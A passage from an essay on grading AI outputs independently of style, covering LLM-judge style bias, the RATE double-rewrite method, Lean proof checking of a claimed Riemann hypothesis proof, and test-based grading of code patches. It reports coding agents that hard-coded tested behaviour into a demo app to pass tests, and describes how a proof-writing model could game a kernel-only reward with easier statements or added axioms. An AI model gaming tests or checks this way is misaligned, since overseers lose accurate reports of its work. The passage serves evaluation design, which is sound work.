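The third metric, the Adversarial Win Rate, uses the same formula, but the weaker idea is presented persuasively and the stronger one plainly. Ties count as failures in both metrics, so a judge can't do well by giving every idea the same score.

The four general-purpose judges averaged 0.504 for recognising substance and 0.554 for resisting packaging. Restyling also affected which ideas would be selected, changing 4.6% of the membership of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30.

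Ji and colleagues then added a small trained model that names the style of each idea, estimates how far the writing departs from neutral, and adds an instruction for the judge, such as not to reward elaboration. The judge receives this output along with the idea. Recognition of substance rose from 0.504 to 0.759, and resistance to packaging rose from 0.554 to 0.899, but the Style Bias Index fell only from 0.566 to 0.501.

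That small fall is an average across judges. The index dropped for the two smaller judges but rose for the two larger ones, from about 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2, possibly because they began to use more of the scale. That would widen every gap between scores, including those due to style. Whatever the reason, the module mostly made judges better at telling strong ideas from weak ones and did much less to make them ignore style.

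Some of the remaining "bias" may be legitimate. Human annotators checked a sample of the rewrites and found that 97.5% of the paraphrases kept the scientific substance, compared with 92.5% of the overconfident versions and 87.5% of those that combined grand claims, novelty and practical promise. As in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, a more confident rewrite can make a stronger claim, so a judge that lowers its score for rigour may be responding to a real difference in content. The wordier versions have a similar problem because they add detail by design. Reporting each type of rewrite separately lets readers disregard the types they don't accept.

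### Rewriting twice

Language models often make changes that nobody asked for when they rewrite a text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, describe a film review full of misspellings that a reward model scored at −7.6. When they asked GPT-4o to change the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that the reward model dislikes opening vowels.

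Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, reversing the requested change, and compare the two rewrites with each other. When GPT-4o made the review begin with a vowel again, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so the opening letter had made no difference.

In symbols, let R(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of y that has the feature under test, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. If the original answer lacks the feature, the estimated effect is

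R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

If the original has the feature, the rewriter removes it first and then restores it:

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

RATE averages these differences over many answers.

In an invented example, a plain answer scores 6.0. A language model adds headings and bullet points, and the new version scores 7.4. The model then removes them, and the result scores 6.5. This last version has the same layout as the original but scores 0.5 points more because the model also smoothed some clumsy sentences. Both rewrites have the smoother sentences, so the effect of the formatting is 7.4 − 6.5 = 0.9 points, rather than the 1.4-point difference between the original and the first rewrite.

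Reber and colleagues tested RATE by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. When they used a single rewrite, adding more typos increased the false effect of the opening letter, but with two rewrites the effect stayed near zero. They also applied RATE to several leading reward models and found that length had much less effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested. They conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This is a reason for caution about the older evidence, but it doesn't show that every reward model is safe to train against. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

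RATE assumes that the rewriter's incidental changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature. This would fail if the model reorganised the argument when adding headings but not when removing them. RATE also assumes that these changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. This would fail if smoother sentences counted for more in a well-formatted answer. Even when both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average, so the 0.9 for a single answer is a rough estimate.

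Rewriting twice also can't fix a change of substance that comes and goes with the style. Suppose the model turns "may" into "will" when asked to sound confident, and turns it back when asked to sound cautious. The two rewrites then make different claims, and RATE attributes the whole difference in score to tone. Someone still has to check the substance. (Rewriting can also be a step in grading itself, which raises separate questions.)

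### How often a verdict changes

For a judge that picks the better of two answers, the natural measure is how often a rewrite reverses its choice. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, uses cases where LLM judges disagree with people to find features that might be misleading the judges. It then takes cases where the two agree, rewrites answers to change one of those features, and counts the reversals. EconoTimes, in *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, gives the average rates:

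| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, changed its choice in 39.4% of cases when answers were turned into comprehensive lists. In separate tests, changing the length of answers reversed 36.6% of its judgments.

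The judge had originally agreed with people in the cases used for measurement, so a reversal is a move away from human preference only if the rewrite didn't improve the answer. A comprehensive list may contain more than the answer it replaced, and advice focused on implementation may be more useful. Professional tone and jargon are closer to pure presentation, and their reversal rates are lower.

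The figure for length can be consistent with Soumik's finding that GPT-4o had almost no preference between longer and shorter answers (−0.04), although the two seem to conflict. If a judge switches to the longer answer in 18% of cases and to the shorter one in another 18%, its average preference is zero and its reversal rate is 36%. The two experiments used different answers, so this may not be why their results differ, but the possibility is a good reason to report both average preference and reversal rate.

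Starting from cases where the grader disagrees with people turns up features that nobody thought to list. *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search by using a language model to look for unknown biases in judges. Such searches are most useful when repeated during training, because a model trained against a grader may learn a feature that the original test outputs didn't contain.

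## Grading proofs by formal verification

Mathematics offers the clearest example of a grader that can't come to favor a style of prose, because it never reads any. If someone writes a proof in the formal language of a proof assistant, a program can check every step, however well or badly the proof is explained. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are too many steps.

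### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a theorem has two parts, a statement and a proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, starts with a tiny example:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`

The statement is "2 = 2". The proof should come after "by", but the author has written "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of any proof.

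People and AI systems rarely write out every logical step. Instead, they call tactics, small programs that search for the steps and assemble them into a complete formal proof. Another program, the kernel, then checks this proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Tactics can be complicated and contain bugs, but the kernel should reject any invalid step they produce. Developers keep the kernel small because it is the part everyone has to trust.

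Comments never reach the kernel, and the names of variables make no difference to it. Lean also has a rule called proof irrelevance, which says that any two proofs of the same statement count as equal. If p and q both prove the statement P, then Lean treats

p = q

as true by definition. There are many proofs that the list of primes never ends, for example, some short and elegant and others long and clumsy. Lean treats them all as the same object, so no later theorem can depend on which one the author used. The kernel still has to examine each proof to see whether it is valid. Once it has accepted one, nothing else about the proof matters.

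In the notation of the definition, S is whether the file contains a valid proof of the required statement, and T is everything else about the file, including its length, order and the elegance of the argument. The grade J(S, T) is "accepted" or "rejected" and depends only on S.

Changes in style don't affect the grade as long as the formal proof remains valid. But a missing bracket, which a human reader would forgive, can make Lean reject the whole file. Length can also matter, because a checker may run out of time or memory before it finishes. The checker rejects a proof with one small, repairable gap just as it rejects nonsense, so its grade is hard to use for partial credit.

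### The order of the checks

Someone who writes an honest proof in Lean's editor can rely on the two blue ticks that appear beside a finished theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends much stricter checks for what it calls malicious proofs, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. This is sensible even if the model doesn't intend to cheat, because training that rewards acceptance will reinforce any trick that gets a file accepted.

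The strictest checks use Lean's Comparator, which compares a trusted file (the challenge) with the file being graded (the solution) in four main steps. Its documentation explains what it guarantees and under what conditions.

1. **Fix the statement separately.** Someone trustworthy writes the challenge, which contains the theorem's statement with "sorry" where the proof should go. They do this before compiling anything from the other party, since compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs, and one of those could rewrite the challenge to ask for something easier.
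2. **Restrict the axioms.** An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a solution could "prove" anything by declaring it an axiom. The person running the check lists the axioms that the solution may use, normally Lean's three standard ones. This also catches an unfinished proof, because Lean records every "sorry" as an axiom.
3. **Compare the challenge with the solution.** Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, and exports the proof as inert data. It then confirms that both files state the same theorem, including every definition that the statement relies on. A solution that quietly redefined "prime" would fail here.
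4. **Use a second kernel.** A bug in one kernel might let a false proof through, so Comparator can also run the proof through kernels that other people wrote independently. A false proof would then have to get past all of them.

Even with these checks, we still have to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, that the sandbox and Comparator work, and that the kernels don't share a bug. We also have to assume that the challenge means what its author intended, which is the only assumption that arises anew with every theorem.

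The guarantee is weaker when the challenge requires an object as well as a proof. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a conjecture is true. The challenge leaves a blank for the answer, which should be "true" or "false", and requires a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. A model can fill the blank with the conjecture itself and trivially prove the equivalence. The Lean documentation gives this example with the Riemann hypothesis, and says that another verifier, possibly a person, must always check such answers. Proof irrelevance makes only proofs interchangeable, so it doesn't remove the need for this check.

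### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. It gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude.

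*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof that Alpöge released without a paper. He published a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines of Lean and no comments. He also had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he chose not to publish. The note covered the mathematics only in fragments. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that "it reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. A grader that relied on the text of the note would probably have failed a correct proof.

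Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four and declared full confidence in the proof.

**Does the formal statement match the informal one?** Alpöge's final theorem used a statement already in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it 16 months before the proof appeared, so it was not written to suit the proof. In a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities said that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it carefully. The joint statement's wording did not cover four further theorems, which state the generalized Riemann hypothesis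 for a family called Dirichlet L-functions. However, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explains what all five theorems say in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

Compiling the code can be a serious obstacle to checking a large proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims until the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT, and then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon, were among the first to compile the code for the Riemann proof. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.

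**Does it prove that statement?** Community members wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement exactly. Maier reports that volunteers also found the Mathlib files in use were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

A false proof could pass by exploiting a bug in the kernel, and Lean has had at least one bug that could have allowed this. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the argument, reported that two independent kernels had accepted the complete proof before midnight UTC on the day of its release. Others followed, including con-leche and con-ron, which come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. Rubinstein ran nanoda, one of the independent kernels,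 over the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on, and it found no errors.

The accounts differ slightly on how much of the checking had finished. The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Maier writes that the next morning the official kernel had accepted every module but was still checking the full export. The two accounts may be counting different runs. No checker had rejected anything. Slashdot's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which summarises the reports in Scientific American, says Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

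A rewrite soon made the remaining runs less important. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran Comparator in its strictest mode, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted the new proof. He ran it without the sandbox, which his cluster didn't allow, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

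The two versions also illustrate proof irrelevance in grading. One is enormous and the other fairly compact, but both get the same mark because they prove the same statement. An LLM judge that compared them would have to decide how much the difference in length should count.

### When the formal statement says something else

Lean can verify that a proof proves a statement, but a person still has to read the statement to check that it is the intended one.

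Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean compiles even though it is false. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The two-line version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it fails when a, b and c are all zero.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the error eventually comes to light. Mistakes that make a statement easier are more dangerous. The extreme value theorem, familiar from calculus, says that a continuous function f on a closed interval [a, b] reaches a highest value somewhere in the interval. More exactly,

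there is a c in [a, b] such that, for every x in [a, b], f(x) ≤ f(c).

Now change the order of the phrases:

for every x in [a, b], there is a c in [a, b] such that f(x) ≤ f(c).

The second version looks much the same but is trivial, since c can simply be x. It holds for every function, continuous or not. A third version is

there is a number M such that, for every x in [a, b], f(x) ≤ M.

This version does need continuity, but it states only that the function has an upper bound, not that it attains a maximum. Lean would accept a correct proof of any of the three under the name "extreme value theorem". Comparator would also accept a correct proof of the wrong version if that version were in the challenge.

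A quick reading could easily miss two of these errors, and real statements are often much longer. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. When Buzzard wrote, he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries in the list.

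Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the theorem was stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist, so the proof is good evidence against that kind of error. But it is no evidence against a list that includes too many groups, because adding groups to the list makes it easier to prove that every group of the given kind is on it.

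Besides reading a statement, one can test it by deriving something that should follow from it. Volunteers combined the Riemann proof with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A formal statement that was accidentally too weak would probably not have yielded it. Another test is to try to prove the statement without its main assumption. The rearranged extreme value theorem fails this test because its proof never uses continuity. The same problem affects formal specifications for programs.

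The risk is greatest when one model writes both the statement and the proof, and the reward depends only on whether the kernel accepts the result. The model can then raise its reward most easily by writing easier statements. A developer can avoid this by taking the statement from a library that experts have vetted, or by having someone with no stake in the outcome write it.

Sometimes the formal statement is good but is not the paper's theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In around 38 of the 290 cases that Buzzard counts, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a grader that gave credit for including Lean code that compiles would have credited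 these papers with results that Lean had not checked.

### Proofs in ordinary language

More than half of those 722 papers had no Lean code, so a person or a model has to read them. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error. A wrong sign is one character in what may be an otherwise excellent paper, and a reader who goes by the quality of the writing will miss it. (Three papers out of roughly 400 is under 1%, but this counts only the errors that someone has found.)

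A second proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how slow and uncertain such reading can be. Hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

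In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) declined to take those reports at face value, since ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. Persiflage doubted the draft anyway, mainly because of rumours about Masullo's earlier claims, while admitting that this could be wrong. An author's reputation is reasonable evidence when there are 940 pages to read and little time. But a style-invariant grader should ignore such cues, and Lean's check of Alpöge's proof did not depend on them.

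A model that grades written proofs may reject a sound argument over a gap that any expert could fill, or pass a fluent argument with a wrong sign in it. A test for both failures would include correct proofs in clumsy prose and polished proofs with a single planted error. It also helps to make the grader identify the first step that fails and explain why, because another reader can check an objection to line 40 much more easily than a score of four out of seven.

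Having a model translate the written proof into Lean does not avoid the problem. If the translation passes, the theorem is true, but the written proof may still be wrong. A translator that meets a gap can fill it or prove the theorem another way, and Lean's kernel will accept the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen make this argument in a paper that Torres summarises. They show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, does not correspond to the written one.

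Whether the written proof can be ignored depends on what the grade is for. A company that wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore it, but a teacher checking a student's argument or a developer training a model to reason correctly in prose can't. A failed translation is also hard to interpret, because the translator or gaps in the library may be at fault rather than the proof.

The attempts to explain the Riemann proof show that a readable account can be far from complete. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 numbered assumptions and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs. Both authors say plainly what is missing. A judge that rewarded clear exposition might still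 prefer either text to the Lean archive, although only the Lean versions prove the theorem.

### What an unread proof doesn't provide

Mathematicians can use a theorem without reading its proof, so a grade of "accepted" is enough for them to rely on it. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the versions now proved no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

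Formal verification isn't enough for people who want to know why the theorem is true, or whether the method would solve other problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that the proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics if it was "correct and understood". Lean had confirmed the proof's correctness within a day or so, but Maier wrote on 22 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end.

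Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage thinks this attitude belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown his proof away. On this view, work on the hypothesis begins with the release, because everyone can now study the proof. Persiflage seems right about the release, since keeping the proof private would not have helped anyone understand it. But the checks can't supply the understanding that Conrad found lacking.

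In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. That is a demanding standard, and most mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read. Relying on Lean is also safer than relying on an eminent referee, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, although repeating it gives only the same one-word answer.

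David Holmes, a co-author of a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions about the work. A kernel's acceptance of a proof doesn't show that anyone fills these roles. Hexagon, a new preprint server, deals with part of the problem by requiring contributors to disclose how much of a paper they understand.

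Training a model with a reward for acceptance alone does not encourage it to write proofs that people can follow. An accepted proof would earn full marks even if it ran to 17 million lines without a comment. The developer can grade readability separately, once the kernel has accepted the proof. The kernel also makes it safer to simplify a proof, because it will catch any step that a rewrite breaks.

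The developer needs to choose the measure of readability carefully. Sernau's group posted its short proof in two editions, one compact and one meant to be readable. The readable edition is about 300,000 lines long, roughly four times as long as the compact one, so a reward for brevity would have favoured the compact edition.

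## Grading code by running it

A grader can also mark code without reading it, by running the program and checking the results. Comments and layout then normally have no effect on the grade.

The best-known example is SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. The model gets the text of a report and the project's code from before the report was resolved. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs tests the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass with the patch. Others already passed, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch succeeds only if it passes every test.

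### Why not compare the code with a correct answer?

Two programs can do the same thing with very different code. One program might add up the numbers from 1 to n with a loop, while another might calculate n(n + 1)/2. A grader that compared the texts would mark these as different. To avoid such mistakes by analyzing the code, it would have to decide whether two programs behave the same on every input, which no program can do for every pair of programs.

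The proof is short. Suppose someone had a program that could always decide equivalence. Take any program P and any input x. Write a program Q that runs P on x, throws away whatever P produces, and then prints 0. Let Z be a program that prints 0 immediately. Then

Q is equivalent to Z if and only if P eventually stops on x.

So the equivalence checker could also determine whether a given program P stops on input x. This is the halting problem, and no program can solve it for every P and x, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

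The theorem doesn't rule out proving that two particular programs are equivalent. But a grader has to handle whatever a model submits, so it needs a method that doesn't depend on finding such a proof.

Running code against tests grades it without regard to style, but tests only sample a program's behaviour. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. If a program fails on a share p of the inputs that users will supply, it passes n tests drawn at random from those inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So a program that passes 300 such tests probably fails on less than 1% of those inputs.

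Real test suites are seldom random samples. Programmers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, which is a good way to find bugs they anticipate. The calculation also fails if a model has trained against the same tests. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' results on visible and held-out tests, and acknowledges that even the held-out tests can't certify that a program meets its whole specification.

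### When wrong code passes

Some tests are too weak to detect a fault. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. In one task, people should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so a patch that still required one could pass.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for faulty tests. They added tests for code that the existing ones didn't reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch those. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place.

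Some of the rejected patches may have been correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found that their new tests depended on details of the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but may have missed others.

Even accurate tests can pass work that isn't what the user asked for. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, had two coding agents rebuild a data table as a library that other developers could reuse. A library does nothing until an application uses it, so the 222 tests ran on a demonstration app. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests while they worked but saw only the tests' names and results. In seven of those 12, the agent wrote at least some of the tested behaviour straight into the demonstration app and left the library's version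 unused or missing. All seven scored 221 or 222, including one that contained no library.

When the agents had no access to the tests, they built real libraries in all six runs but scored only 148 to 189. Eighteen runs on one task are too few to show how common this is, but the check that Ma and colleagues used is easy to copy. They disabled a function in the library and ran the tests again. If the score didn't change, the app wasn't using that function.

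### When correct code fails

Other tests are too strict because they require something that isn't in the task description. In one of OpenAI's examples, the task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The original solution defined a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A model that solves the problem with a function called `read_hint` fails with an import error.

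This makes presentation affect the grade again. Renaming the function turns a fail into a pass, even though it changes nothing the user asked for.

The unstated detail can also be part of the program's output. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task in which a date-entry form should stop crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns whatever the person typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. The task doesn't specify the return value, so a style-invariant grade should be the same for either one.

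Strict tests also reward models for remembering the original project. One task needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description doesn't explicitly require. While solving it, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter appeared in Django around version 4.1. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, studied a benchmark in which some tests depend on names or file paths that a model cannot infer. The affected parts of projects failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar unaffected parts. Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of agents, but those tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names.

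Aggarwal and Hu estimated how common such tests are. They used two LLM judges to check, from each task's description and tests, whether every reasonable correct patch would pass. The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as overly strict. On tasks whose status was already fairly clear from other evidence, the judges caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

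They then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed patches passed those. The difference supports the judges' flags, but not every patch in the 61% is correct. One of the loosened tests accepts a wrong file path as long as it contains the word "pylint".

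Weak tests inflate scores, and overly strict tests lower them. On the same benchmark, stronger tests took 16.6 points off the leading score, while looser ones would raise an agent's score by as much as 12 points. These errors may not cancel out for a particular model. They also do different kinds of damage in training, because weak tests reward bugs and strict ones punish reasonable choices.

### OpenAI's audits

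OpenAI examined both benchmarks in 2026. In February it reported on 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found that 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any faults in the 362 tasks they didn't review. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

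It withdrew that recommendation in July. By then the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

In the first step of the audit, an automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to pick out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all 731. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of all 731.

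OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. The examples below come from its earlier audit and from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*.

| Fault | Effect on the grade | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct patches fail | The tests import `get_annotation`, a name that the task doesn't give |
| Underspecified prompt | Patches that do all the prompt asks still fail | The prompt describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
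| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete patches pass | The tests for registering without an email address always supply one |
| Misleading prompt | Patches that follow the prompt fail | The prompt asks for an "is not one of" operator, but the tests expect it to be false for a number that isn't on the list |

The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests. Engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the pipeline chose it in 4.1%. Weak tests may be harder to spot because they produce passes, which nobody has a reason to investigate.

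The 30% figure could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The two counts are also not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the pipeline's analysis after forming their own view.

A smaller audit by Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, found similar problems. Datacurve took 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE and had an LLM judge decide which patches worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests in SWE-Bench Pro rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. For DeepSWE the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve had an interest in this result, and its judge could have been wrong, but the way the tests were written could explain the difference. SWE-Bench Pro took its tests from existing projects, whose developers had written them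 to confirm one particular change. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's checkers as written by hand to test observable behaviour. Ding likewise found almost no unstated names in benchmarks whose creators had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

Good tests start from what the program should do. In one experiment in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a model that wrote tests to execute as much of the code as possible caught only 37% of bugs. Its tests ran the faulty lines but didn't check that the results were right.

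Meta's ProgramBench avoids much of the difficulty by using a finished program as the specification. As Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains, the model gets a program it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. The tests don't need to name any internal function, and the model can run the original to check what should happen in a given case.

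### What maintainers would accept

Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough for a project's maintainers. In 2025 the evaluation group METR gave 18 tasks from two open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Research Update* reports that the agent had a 38% success rate on the tests. The researchers then read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could accept without further work. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had formatting problems. Fixing each passing patch would have taken a person an estimated 26 minutes.

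METR published a larger study in March 2026, this time with real maintainers, the developers who decide what a project merges. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch, and either accepted it or asked for changes as they would in normal work. METR told them to ignore whether a patch included tests. The main analysis used patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and assumed the maintainers would reject every patch that had failed them.

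Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the human patches that their projects had merged in the past. They accepted only 68% of these. METR used this as the baseline for the models:

adjusted score = merge rate ÷ 0.68.

Suppose a model passes the tests on 74% of tasks and maintainers would merge its patches for 34%. Its adjusted maintainer score is 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%. Its test score stays at 74% because the human patches pass all the tests, so the adjustment narrows the gap between the two scores from 40 points to 24.

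Across the five models, the adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The size of the gap depends on debatable assumptions. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that reviewers' inconsistency lowers the acceptance rate by the same proportion for AI patches as for human ones. If reviewers recognised some of the human patches, 68% is too high and the adjusted scores are too low. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, and a small check found an exception in only one of 27 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that there may be more exceptions, in which case the true gap is smaller. The agents also had a single attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise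 a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, but others because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem. Better tests could have caught many of those functional failures.

Newer models still often fall short of maintainers' standards on harder tasks. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers set the criteria for patches to their own projects. A patch that fails any essential criterion gets zero. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition sells a coding agent, and its tasks differ from METR's, so we can't tell from this score whether the gap has narrowed.

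### Is readability style or substance?

Whether running code is enough to grade it depends on how the code will be used. If someone needs a script to convert one file and will then delete the script, only the converted file matters. But a maintainer may have to debug and extend a patch for years, so its style matters too.

Suppose a patch copies a 40-line function when it could have called the one already in the project. The program behaves the same either way today, but if someone later fixes a bug in one copy without knowing about the other, the bug remains in the second copy. A grade meant to measure the patch's value to the project should therefore treat the duplication as substance rather than style, even though no test of the program's current behaviour will detect it.

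The choice between naming conventions such as `user_name` and `userName` hardly matters, but using both in one project makes the code harder to search and read. A grader can reward a patch for matching the surrounding code without preferring either convention.

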